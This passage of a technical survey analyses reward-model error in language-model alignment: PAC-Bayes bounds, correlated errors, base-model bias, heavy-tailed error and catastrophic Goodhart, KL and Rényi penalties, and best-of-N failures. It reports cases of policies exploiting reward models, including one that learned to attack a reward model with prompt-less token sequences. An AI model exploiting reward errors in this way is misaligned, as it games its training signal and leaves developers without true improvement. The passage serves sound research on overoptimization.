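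Pakman and colleagues investigated whether the amount of data explains the conflict. Earlier experiments against the volume hypothesis had used at most 32 training examples, while experiments in favour had used many more. The team took small networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, and estimated how many settings of the weights gave each combination of training and test accuracy. To do this, they used a random walk that visits rare accuracy levels about as often as common ones. The table compares the typical test accuracy, in per cent, of a randomly sampled network that fits all the training data with the average for gradient descent. The images show handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and all results are for the team's basic network.

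| Images | Training examples | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 9.1 |

They made twelve comparisons, training three networks on each set of images with and without small batches. In all twelve, the gap was narrower with 600 examples than with 30, but in four it widened between 300 and 600. The pattern is also weaker when counting errors instead of correct answers. On MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Together, these error ratios don't show that the two procedures are becoming interchangeable.

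The method is also far too slow for a reward model with billions of weights. The longest run took 645 hours for a network with about 152,000 weights.

Even complete agreement on such tasks would leave a gap in the argument, because these experiments measured accuracy on new images of the same kind as the training images, whereas policy optimisation moves to responses that the training data rarely contain. Pakman and colleagues point out that how well a model generalises depends on which new cases we test as well as on the training set.

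### What a PAC-Bayes bound adds

A PAC-Bayes bound uses a prior without assuming that the prior is true. Suppose a list of reward models and a prior P(f) over it are fixed before any data arrive. Let L(f) be the average error of f on the training distribution D, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let L̂(f) be its average error on m independent examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, L(f) exceeds L̂(f) by t or more with probability at most e^(−2mt²).

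Now divide a total failure allowance δ among the functions, giving each one the share δP(f), and choose t so that e^(−2mt²) equals that share. The shares add up to δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f on the list satisfies

L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + √( [log(1/P(f)) + log(1/δ)] / 2m ).

Functions with a high prior probability get a tighter bound. Pakman and colleagues interpret guess and check similarly. If each guess succeeds with probability p, the search takes about 1/p guesses, so it is like choosing from a list of 1/p functions, and log(1/p) replaces log(1/P(f)).

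Training has a random outcome, so we want a bound for a whole distribution Q over reward models. The basic PAC-Bayes inequality provides one:

E_Q[L] ≤ E_Q[L̂] + √( [KL(Q‖P) + log(2√m/δ)] / 2m ).

To prove the inequality, let φ(f) = 2m(L(f) − L̂(f))². Every Q satisfies E_Q[φ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[e^φ], and with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, E_P[e^φ] is at most 2√m/δ. The inequality follows because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. It holds for every Q at once, including one that depends on the data.

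With 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a KL divergence of 14 nats (about 20 bits), the last term is 0.033. With a divergence of 5,000 nats, it is 0.5, which is too large to be useful. The bound still holds when the prior is badly chosen, but it is looser.

The bound doesn't conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems because it applies to new examples from D, not to responses that D leaves out. If the optimised policy gives some responses 20 times as often as they occur in D, an average error of 3.3% on D could become 67% on the policy's responses.

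The average over Q can also hide a few disastrous reward models. Suppose 1% of seeds produce a model that overrates every response in a set that has probability 0.005 under D. These models add at most 0.00005 to the average error, far less than the bound can detect, but full optimisation would fail in 1% of runs.

### Rare errors that add up

A distribution over reward functions also determines which errors occur together. Suppose there are 5,000 kinds of input that the training data rarely cover, and for each kind the reward model overrates a worthless response with probability 0.001. Suppose too that optimisation is thorough enough to exploit any such error. The probability that a training run has at least one such error is as follows.

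| How the errors occur | At least one error | Average number of errors in a run that has any |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 99.3% | 5 |
| In 500 groups of 10 | 39.4% | 13 |
| In 50 groups of 100 | 4.9% | 102 |
| All together | 0.1% | 5,000 |

The calculation for independent errors is 1 − 0.999^5000. In the middle rows, the errors within a group always occur together and the groups are independent. The average number of errors per run, including runs with no errors, is 5 in every row, so a developer who measured only the average error rate could not tell the four cases apart. If we know only that each error has a probability of 0.001, the overall probability could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%.

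A likelihood analysis can therefore be as alarming as a worst-case analysis, even though every individual error is improbable. We would expect independent errors from a learner that treats each kind of input separately. A learner that generalises judges new responses by features they share with familiar ones, so a mistake about one feature affects many responses at once. Its failures should be less frequent but broader. Marklund and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, which is closer to the case at the top of the table.

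The bottom row is reassuring only because the shared error is rare. If the error is the simplest rule that fits the data, as with the length rule above, nearly every training run will make it, so the probability of failure will be close to 100% no matter how strongly the errors are correlated.

### Errors that survive a change of seed

Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, which provides some evidence of how errors vary between runs. For each size, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five models and fine-tuned each one five times per task. The pretraining seeds changed both the initial weights and the sample of web text.

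When one reward model picked the best of several responses, other models from the same pretraining run scored its picks lower than it did, and models from different pretraining runs scored them lower still. The same happened with larger models. Some of the errors were therefore specific to one pretraining run, so averaging models from several runs should reduce them.

Averaging several reward models helped to some extent. With the largest of these models, summaries chosen by a single model beat the reference policy's 85.3% of the time. Summaries chosen by the average of five models that differed only in fine-tuning won 87.3% of the time, and those chosen by the average of five models from different pretraining runs won 90% of the time. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may have shared some of these models' mistakes.

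Reinforcement learning exposed errors that averaging several reward models didn't remove. In the data on helpful dialogue, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, so people showed no preference for lists. After optimisation, lists made up roughly half of the answers for three of the five reward models and for the average of all five. When the researchers optimised summaries for quality using the average of five reward models, the summaries doubled in length. When they optimised for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. This happened with every reward model.

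We can describe the error on an unfamiliar response as the sum of a part that all the models share and a part that varies between pretraining runs. Suppose these have variances of 1 and 4. Averaging five models from different pretraining runs cuts the total variance from 5 to 1.8, but adding more models can never bring it below 1. Agreement among the models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Twenty-five models from five pretraining runs are also not 25 independent draws from P(R̂ | S), and treating them as independent would make an analyst too confident in the estimated failure rate.

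The experiment can't establish where the shared errors came from. All 25 models had the same architecture, pretraining corpus, human judgements and training objective, and any of these could be responsible.

### What the base model contributes

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) varied the base model, the language model that developers turn into a reward model. They began with ten leading public reward models, built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, and had each one score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to each of 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

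Reward models built on Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher than those built on Llama did, and ranked words about individual achievement and freedom lower. The ten highest-scoring answers for the Gemma group included on average 5 words about relationships and none about achievement or freedom, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama group. The word probabilities of the two pretrained language models differed in the same way before any preference training.

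Public reward models differ in many ways, so the researchers then trained their own. They started from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and trained both on the same preference data with the same settings. When they used about 77,000 comparisons from one dataset, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed early, then stabilised about a third of the way through training but did not close.

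They also trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. More data narrowed the gap, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. In a further test, the gap between Qwen, another family of language models, and the other two remained even after 100,000. Reward models from another research group still differed strongly after more than 630,000. That group's training method was meant to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and may have preserved its biases too.

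In Bayesian terms, the base model supplies much of the prior. By the earlier calculation, about 13 informative comparisons cancel prior odds of 1,024 to 1, so it would be strange for a Bayesian learner to need 100,000 to overcome this prior. Perhaps very few of the 100,000 were relevant to love and freedom. Or perhaps training changes a reward model less than Bayesian updating would, for instance because the researchers adjusted only a small set of added weights. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. If informative comparisons are scarce, developers can collect judgements on the disputed values, but if updating is slow, they would need to change the training method.

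These results affect how we should estimate a failure rate, but they don't give one, because a preference for freedom over love isn't an error. A developer who repeats training with new seeds from the same base model will keep the same prior and may see the same bias every time. Changing the base model would show which preferences came from it, but not which of those preferences people share. The researchers fixed their random seeds, so we don't know how much the gap would vary between runs.

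### Two nearly identical designs

The learner's design can matter even when the base model and the data are the same. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two ways of getting a score out of a language model. An explicit reward model summarises the prompt x and response y as a list of numbers h, and computes the score as a weighted sum of them, r = ⟨u, h⟩. An implicit reward model uses the probability that the language model gives to the response,

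r = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where π is the model being trained, π₀ is the model before training and β is a constant. Methods that train a policy directly on comparisons rely on this second formula. Both designs can use the same Bradley–Terry training objective.

Explicit and implicit reward models learn different things from the same comparison. An explicit model also raises the score of any new response whose summary h is more like the preferred response's than the rejected one's. Paraphrases usually have similar summaries, so a paraphrase of the preferred response usually scores higher too. An implicit model raises the probability of the particular words in the preferred response. Because the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to one, this can lower the probability of other words with the same meaning.

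Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The training data always preferred agreement, expressed in one of four ways, to disagreement. Both designs ranked the original answers perfectly. With paraphrased answers, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit models only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have been right half the time, so the implicit models had nearly always learned the opposite preference for the new wording, which is an extreme case of errors that occur together.

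The researchers then trained both designs from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using three random seeds for each. The two datasets were UltraFeedback, which covers general chat, and RewardMATH, which covers mathematics. The figures are the percentage of comparisons that the reward models ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same kind of data | 0.752 | 0.646 |
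| UltraFeedback | New wording | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| UltraFeedback | New subject | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| RewardMATH | Same kind of data | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardMATH | New subject | 0.505 | 0.517 |

The mathematics results are a clear example of underspecification. An ordinary accuracy test could not have distinguished the two designs, but on other problems with different wording, one was nearly perfect and the other was close to guessing. The gap of 0.47 is more than sixty times the standard deviation between seeds, which was at most 0.007. A developer who varied only the seed would have concluded that the learner was very stable.

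A simplicity prior based only on the architecture would also miss this difference, because how simple a reward function is depends on how the learner represents it. The explicit design can easily express a rule about meaning, while the implicit one can easily express a rule about particular words. An analyst therefore has to specify P(R̂ | S) for a particular design as well as a particular base model.

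Neither design was better everywhere. After training on general chat, the implicit models were more accurate on mathematics and code (0.720 against 0.621), and Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. These are accuracies on fixed sets of comparisons, not regrets after optimisation, so we can't infer from them which design would fail more often in use. That will probably depend on whether the optimised policy mostly rewords familiar answers or moves into subjects that the training data don't cover.

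## How the data distribution and the tails of reward error change the answer

The learner's design affects which responses its reward model misjudges. The resulting harm also depends on how large the rare errors are and whether they raise the scores of bad responses. Suppose a response gets the score U = V + X, where V is now the true value of that single response and X is the reward model's error. Policy optimisation selects for high U, which can come from a high V, a high X or both.

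### What a high score implies about true value

Suppose the true value V and the error X are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected true value of a response is then half its score V + X, however high the score, so a response that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. The density of a pair (V, X) is proportional to e^(−(V² + X²)/2). The relative density is e^(−8) when error alone produces the score of 4, and e^(−4), about 55 times as much, when V and X are both 2.

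This changes if large errors are common enough. Error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than e^(−ct) for every positive c, and light-tailed otherwise. For example, if the error X satisfies P(X > t) = 1/t², an error above 10 has a probability of 1%. That probability is about 0.005% under an exponential distribution with mean 1, and less than one in 10²³ under the standard normal.

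When the error has heavy tails, an enormous score is more likely to come from one enormous error than from a moderate error combined with an unusually good response. Suppose V is still standard normal but X follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve for which the probability of exceeding a large value t shrinks roughly as 1/t³. At a score of 20, the expected V is then only about 0.2, compared with 10 under normal error. At a score of 100, it is about 0.04, almost back to its average of 0.

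Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this happens in general when the error is independent of V, is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than V. In this outcome, which they call catastrophic Goodhart, the score grows without limit while true value ends up no better than with no optimisation.

True value usually has a ceiling, as in the earlier examples. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out what best-of-N does in that case. Suppose half of all responses are good (V = 1), half are bad (V = 0), and the error doesn't depend on whether a response is good. The table gives the probability that a response with a given score is good. All three error distributions have a scale of 1, and the Laplace distribution has exactly exponential tails.

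| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

More draws keep helping under normal error but stop helping under Laplace error. Under Student's t error, they eventually undo the earlier gains. The tail alone doesn't determine when the decline begins. In simulations by Kwa and colleagues with up to 65,536 draws, true value peaked at roughly 100 to 1,000 draws in five of six combinations with lognormal or Student's t error, but much later in the sixth.

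### How heavy tails defeat a KL penalty

Developers use a KL penalty to stop a policy from chasing errors like these. Kwa and colleagues prove that it can fail completely. Suppose scores under the reference policy satisfy P(U > t) = 1/t² for t of at least 1, so that responses scoring above t have an average score of 2t. Now take a policy that behaves like the reference policy, except that it gives a total probability of 10/t to responses scoring above t. Its mean score is higher by about

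(10/t) × 2t = 20,

whatever t is. The KL divergence is approximately

(10/t) · log( (10/t) / (1/t²) ) = (10/t) · log(10t),

which shrinks as t grows. It is about 0.01 for t = 10,000 and under 0.0002 for t = 1,000,000. We could replace the 10 with 1,000 to raise the mean by about 2,000, and a large enough t would still make the divergence negligible. Their Theorem 1 says that, for any heavy-tailed distribution, some policy has a mean score as high as we like and a divergence as small as we like. Another theorem extends this to language models whose score depends only on the finished text.

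At t = 10,000, the new policy differs from the reference policy only about 0.1% of the time. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average true reward can change by at most about 0.001, so almost all of the gain of 20 is error. Regret also stays close to the reference policy's. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation achieved nothing, and it implies high regret only if the reference policy was already bad.

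Light-tailed scores don't allow this. If scores are standard normal, raising the mean by m requires a KL divergence of at least m²/2, so a gain of 20 requires at least 200 instead of 0.01. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error X is light-tailed and independent of the true value V, and V is light-tailed with no upper limit, then average true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. When V and X are both standard normal, a penalty of weight λ raises each of them by 1/λ on average, so half of the gain in score is a gain in true value.

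The positive result is too broad as stated, because exponential error also counts as light-tailed. If the error has an exponential distribution with mean 1, giving probability c/t to errors above t raises both the mean error and the divergence by about c. When λ is below 1, the optimiser can therefore increase its objective without limit while true value does not change. The matching theorem about selecting responses above a threshold avoids this problem by requiring tails that shrink faster than any exponential.

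A ceiling on scores would also rule out unlimited gains. A model that can produce only finitely many texts has a highest possible score, so Theorem 1 matters in practice when the highest scores are enormous compared with ordinary ones. But capping scores can distort the goal. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading system with clipped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses. Rescaling scores doesn't help best-of-N if it keeps the responses in the same order.

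Another option is to penalise the coverage coefficient instead, which for the policy above stays at about 101 for every t. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study a family of such penalties, the Rényi divergences

D_α(π‖π₀) = log( Σ π(y)^α · π₀(y)^(1−α) ) / (α − 1), with α > 1.

For α = 2, the Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient. A fixed Rényi divergence provably limits the gain in average score whenever the tails shrink at least as fast as e^(−t^θ) for some positive θ, up to a constant scale. This condition covers some heavy tails, such as e^(−√t), but not 1/t². The limit applies only to the score, so it restrains error but doesn't guarantee that true reward improves.

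Zhang and colleagues made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs, then trained a language model on the results. They used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true reward. The stand-in's score rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but generally rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties. However, every run used the same penalty weight, and a Rényi divergence with α above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence. The Rényi runs therefore had a stronger penalty as well as a different kind of penalty, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

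### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues had two open reward models, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter language model Pythia and the other called Starling 7B-alpha, score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The Pythia model's scores looked normally distributed, but it was unclear whether Starling's were. Starling's scores did look roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B, which is much closer to a realistic reference policy than random tokens are.

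Random samples rarely contain extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for them by repeatedly swapping tokens to raise Starling's score. If a policy wrote the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama, its average score would rise by only about 0.02. Its KL divergence from Llama would be about 13.35, because Llama would almost never write that text, and the KL penalty would far outweigh the gain in score. Keeping only the top 1.6 in a million of Llama's ordinary responses would produce the same divergence but raise the average score much more.

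These results measure the score U, not the error X. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed U strongly suggests a light-tailed X, because otherwise V and X would both need heavy tails that happened to cancel. They also acknowledge that they searched only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible token sequences.

They don't claim that heavy-tailed error would make catastrophe certain. The policies in Theorem 1 are only one family of high-scoring policies, and the policy that results depends on the details of training. They think that, with a penalty of fixed weight, the score and the divergence are more likely to both grow without limit, in which case true value could grow too.

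They consider failure likely if developers hold the divergence near a fixed target, as some do. In their toy model, a policy controls the quality of its answers, how often it exploits errors and how large those errors are. To raise its score further at the same divergence, it must exploit larger errors and either do so less often or let quality fall. Once the score is high, letting quality fall lowers it much less than exploiting errors less often would.

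The researchers deliberately produced such a failure by training a version of Pythia with a target divergence and adding a heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The text was reasonable at first, but "the" gradually filled more of it as the score passed a billion. They note that clipping the rewards would have prevented this, so the experiment shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is.

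Newer evidence supports the same conclusion for ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues remark that widely used open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompt. They give this as a reason for creating heavy tails artificially, not as a survey finding.

Tails can also change during optimisation. In another of their experiments, a policy learned to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by sending it token sequences without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the attacked model's scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution has, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. Measurements on the reference policy's responses are therefore more informative about best-of-N, which draws from that policy, than about reinforcement learning, which moves away from it.

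### When the error depends on true value

If these reward models have light-tailed errors, the positive result suggests that optimising against them should keep improving true reward. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that true reward eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because error and true value aren't independent, although they can't rule out heavy tails in the reward models used for that study.

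In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption of independence. They model optimisation as keeping only responses that score above a threshold, then study how expected true value changes as the threshold rises.

| Regime | Expected true value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Rises towards its maximum, although score and true value become uncorrelated among the selected responses | V and X jointly normal, with V varying more than X |
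| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | V normal, X heavy-tailed and independent of V |
| Strong | Falls towards its minimum | V exponential, with the largest heavy-tailed errors on responses of low V |

In the benign example, dependence between true value V and error X changes how fast expected true value rises with the threshold, but it still rises. Suppose V has a variance of 4, X has a variance of 1, and their covariance is c. For a high threshold m, expected true value is then about m(4 + c)/(5 + 2c). That is 0.8m with no covariance, 0.71m if c is 1, and 0.88m if c is −0.5. The correlation between score and true value disappears among the selected responses because nearly all of them score just above the threshold, and such small differences in score are little help in predicting true value. The Student's t example, where expected true value fell back to its average, belongs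 to the weak regime.

In the strong example, the true value V is exponential with mean 1 and the error X has the tail P(X > t) = 1/t², with the largest errors occurring where V is close to zero. The expected true value above a high threshold m is about 1/m², which is 0.0025 at m = 20. Optimisation is then worse than picking a response at random, which gives an expected true value of 1.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also report that true value falls faster in this example when the tail is lighter. With a tail of 1/t³, expected true value at m = 20 would be about 0.0001. But fewer responses pass the same threshold when the tail is lighter. With equally selective thresholds, the difference disappears, because keeping the top fraction q of responses gives an expected true value of about q with either tail. This comparison is more relevant to best-of-N, which selects by rank.

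In their summary, they place all light-tailed cases in the benign regime, but they prove this only for jointly normal variables, and it can fail elsewhere. Suppose good responses (V = 1) and bad responses (V = 0) are equally common, and both have normal errors, with a standard deviation of 1 for good responses and 2 for bad ones. A randomly chosen good response outscores a randomly chosen bad one 67% of the time. A response with a score of 2 has a 67% chance of being good, but this falls to 14% at a score of 4 and below 0.1% at a score of 6. Strong optimisation therefore almost always picks a bad response, even though all the errors are light-tailed. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if normal error varies most at one level of true value, best-of-N ends up at that level.

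We can also think of best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring good response and the highest-scoring bad one, as *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) does. The good response has the advantage when there is one of each kind, but with 500 of each, the highest good score is typically about 4 and the highest bad score about 6.

Gui and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in 13 learned reward models on five sets of tasks with checkable answers, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. They tested whether the four highest-scoring of 32 responses to each prompt were correct less often than average. This happened in 6 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task set, all of them in programming. An overall failure rate of 9% would hide the difference between programming, where nearly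 half of the reward models had the problem, and the other tasks, where none did.

One of the six was a Starling reward model with 7 billion parameters. Choosing the program it scored highest out of 32 yielded a correct program 16.5 percentage points less often than choosing at random, even though Kwa and colleagues had found Starling's scores to be roughly normally distributed on ordinary text.

The shape of the score distribution was also a poor warning sign in general. Gui and colleagues tested how well different measures predicted where a limit on N would improve results, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The correctness of the top-scoring responses reached 0.983 and ordinary ranking accuracy 0.972, but the spread of the highest scores reached only 0.355, no better than guessing. Only nine of the 130 cases were positive, so these figures could change with more data. Still,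 they suggest that measuring whether scores are heavy-tailed would miss much of the risk at these values of N.

### What a likelihood analysis must know about the data

Uneven training data can make the error in a response's score depend on the response's true value. Suppose there are 100 good kinds of response, worth 1, and 100 bad kinds, worth 0. A learner scores each kind by averaging the judgements of that kind, and each judgement is right on average but has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. A score based on k judgements then has a standard deviation of 1/√k. The table compares two ways of distributing 10,100 judgements.

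| Judgements per good kind | Judgements per bad kind | Typical highest good score | Typical highest bad score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 3.5 | 0.25 |

If bad behaviour is rare in the data, full optimisation nearly always picks a bad kind of behaviour and has a regret of 1. If good behaviour is rare, it picks a good kind and has no regret. Yet the mean squared error on the training distribution is about 0.02 in both cases. Developers often collect responses from a reference policy that already behaves fairly well, so very bad behaviour is probably rare in many real datasets.

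A likelihood analysis therefore requires knowing which behaviour is rare in the training data, how fast error grows as behaviour becomes rarer, and whether the largest errors fall on good or bad responses. Uneven data can also create heavy tails. In the example, the error for each kind of response is normal, but the kinds have very different numbers of judgements, so the error across all responses has heavier tails than a normal distribution. Student's t distribution is also a mixture of normal distributions with different spreads.

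The learner's inductive bias affects how fast error grows. A Bayesian learner, for example, might pull each score towards 0.5, more strongly when less evidence supported it. The highest bad score in the first row would then fall to about 0.9 while the highest good score stayed near 1.2, so full optimisation would usually pick a good kind.

Behaviour can also be unfamiliar because of its format. Gui and colleagues used a reward model called Tulu to score 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the model received both question and answer, accuracy was highest at N = 64 and didn't clearly fall afterwards. Without the question, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had dropped by six percentage points at N = 256. Accuracy didn't clearly fall when they replaced the question with a placeholder in the usual chat format, so the unusual format may have mattered more than the missing information.

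The main difficulty is that data are scarcest in the tails. Suppose one response in 100,000 has heavy-tailed error and all the others have normal error. The overall distribution is heavy-tailed, but a sample of 16,000 responses has an 85% chance of containing none of the heavy-tailed cases, and its errors would then look normally distributed. A training run that generates millions of responses would produce such cases repeatedly.

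Statistical methods for tails can't make up for missing data. The standard Hill estimator measures how far the k highest values lie above the next one on a logarithmic scale. *Best-of-Tails* explains that a small k uses only extreme values but gives an unstable estimate, while a large k includes ordinary values that follow a different pattern. With the top 16 values from a sample of 16,000, the standard error is about 25% of the estimate. Using the top 1,600 would reduce it to 2.5%, but most of those values might be of little use for estimating the extremes. Measuring the tail of the error is harder still, because someone must also establish the true value of each extreme response.

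Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-N results up to a given N can never rule out a decline at larger N, because the reward error could lie in a part of the tail too small to affect those results. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a worst-case conclusion from the same uncertainty. They argue that nobody can tell in advance where optimisation will become harmful, that the strong regime is plausibly the default, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on optimisation.

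The proof supports their point about locating the danger in advance, at least for a developer who has only past results to go on. It doesn't support their claim about the default, because a decline isn't probable just because the data can't rule it out. That claim depends on how often large errors favour bad responses, and the results of Gui and colleagues suggest that this frequency varies greatly between programming and other tasks.

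## Criteria between the worst case and the average

A developer who knew exactly how often training ends in high regret would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Suppose there are two schemes for training a policy. Scheme A leads to a regret of 1 with probability p and otherwise to no regret. Scheme B always leads to a regret of 0.1, perhaps because it keeps the policy close to the reference policy.

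Developers who agree on the facts can still choose different schemes because they want to avoid different things. If p is 0.05, scheme A has an expected regret of 0.05, half that of scheme B, so a developer who wants the lowest expected regret chooses A. One who wants the smallest worst case chooses B, because its regret is never above 0.1. One who tolerates at most a 1% chance of regret above 0.5 also chooses B, because A's chance is 5%.

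Nobody knows p exactly. If the evidence shows only that p lies between 0.001 and 0.2, scheme A's expected regret could be as high as 0.2, so a developer who minimises the worst expected regret over this range chooses B. If further tests lower the upper end of the range to 0.05, the developer switches to A. Someone who looks only at the largest possible regret would ignore those tests and keep choosing B.

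### Four rules and the objections to them

The standard rule in decision theory is to minimise expected loss, or equivalently to maximise expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four main challenges to this rule. Two matter here: people may be averse to risk, and they may lack precise probabilities.

When p is 0.05, following the rule means accepting a 5% chance of disaster to avoid a small certain loss, which many people would consider reckless. The usual reply is that the loss should already reflect how bad each outcome is. If a regret of 1 is thirty times as bad as a regret of 0.1, it should count as a loss of 3 when a regret of 0.1 counts as 0.1. A's expected loss is then 0.15, compared with 0.1 for B, so the rule favours B.

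The lack of a precise p is harder to deal with. A developer could assign probabilities to the values of p between 0.001 and 0.2 and use the average. If every value is equally likely, the average is 0.1005 and B is very slightly better. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, so that p is as likely to lie between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1, the average is 0.038 and A is much better. Both are natural ways to express ignorance, and the evidence doesn't favour either.

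Abraham Wald's minimax rule needs no probabilities. It selects the option whose largest loss is smallest, so it would choose scheme B even if scheme A failed only once in a billion runs. Its defenders reserve it for cases where nobody has usable probabilities, or where an opponent, such as a hostile user, picks the outcome.

Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule compares each option with the best one available in the same circumstances. The gap between them is the option's regret, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose an ambitious policy scores 0.9 on ordinary tasks and 0.1 on very hard ones, a timid policy scores 0.3 and 0.2, and no other policy does better on either kind of task. Wald's rule, applied to the scores, picks the timid policy because its lowest score is higher. Savage's rule picks the ambitious policy because its largest regret is 0.1, compared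 with 0.6 for the timid one. The losses for schemes A and B are already regrets, so the two rules agree there.

The standard objection to Savage's rule is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the choice between two others. Suppose the true reward is either R₁ or R₂. The table shows the reward three policies receive in each case, and their largest regrets before and after policy H becomes available.

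| Policy | Earns under R₁ | Earns under R₂ | Largest regret without H | Largest regret with H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| G | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| H | 0 | 0.9 | – | 0.8 |

With only F and G available, the rule picks G. Adding H makes it pick F, even though F and G earn the same as before. One reply is that H shows how much a policy could have earned under R₂, which makes G's poor result there a bigger failure. The problem is also smaller in reward learning, because regret usually compares a policy with the best policy the system could follow, and the set of possible policies doesn't normally change during an analysis.

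The rule that switched from B to A when the range of p narrowed uses a set of probability distributions rather than one. Such sets have a long history (*Imprecise Probabilities*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if they were maximising the lowest expected utility over a set of distributions. One of the axioms, uncertainty aversion, says that someone who is indifferent between two uncertain options never considers a random mixture of them worse than either. The rule reduces to minimising expected loss when the set contains one distribution, and to Wald's rule when it contains every possible distribution.

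One objection to the cautious rule is that only the worst distribution in the set matters, so a developer who knows that p is between 0.001 and 0.2 acts exactly like one who is certain that it is 0.2. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* suggests a reply by separating two standards. Choosing A over B is objectively rational if A does at least as well on average under every distribution in the set, and subjectively rational if A's worst average is at least as good as B's. When p is at most 0.05, A is better under every distribution, so choosing A is objectively rational. When p may be as high as 0.2, A is better below 0.1 and B is better above it, so neither choice is objectively rational. Someone still has to decide, and the cautious rule is one way to do so.

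Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares this rule with several others that also use a set of distributions. One keeps every option that is best under at least one distribution, which here means both A and B. An optimistic rule uses the most favourable distribution and selects A, because A's expected regret could be as low as 0.001.

### Bounding the value at risk

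A developer who wants to limit the probability of high regret can use value at risk, a measure that banks and investors use for large losses. For a random loss Z and a level α, it is

VaR_α(Z) = the smallest z for which P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α.

When p is 0.05, scheme A's 95% value at risk is 0, because 95% of runs have no regret, but its 99% value at risk is 1. Scheme B's is 0.1 at both levels. Which scheme looks safer therefore depends on the level chosen.

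Brown and Niekum (2017) showed in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* how to bound this figure when the true reward is unknown. In their setting, a robot has a person's demonstrations of a task and a policy that may or may not come from them. They ask how much regret that policy could have under the person's true reward. The probability here is a degree of belief about that reward, not a frequency of failed training runs.

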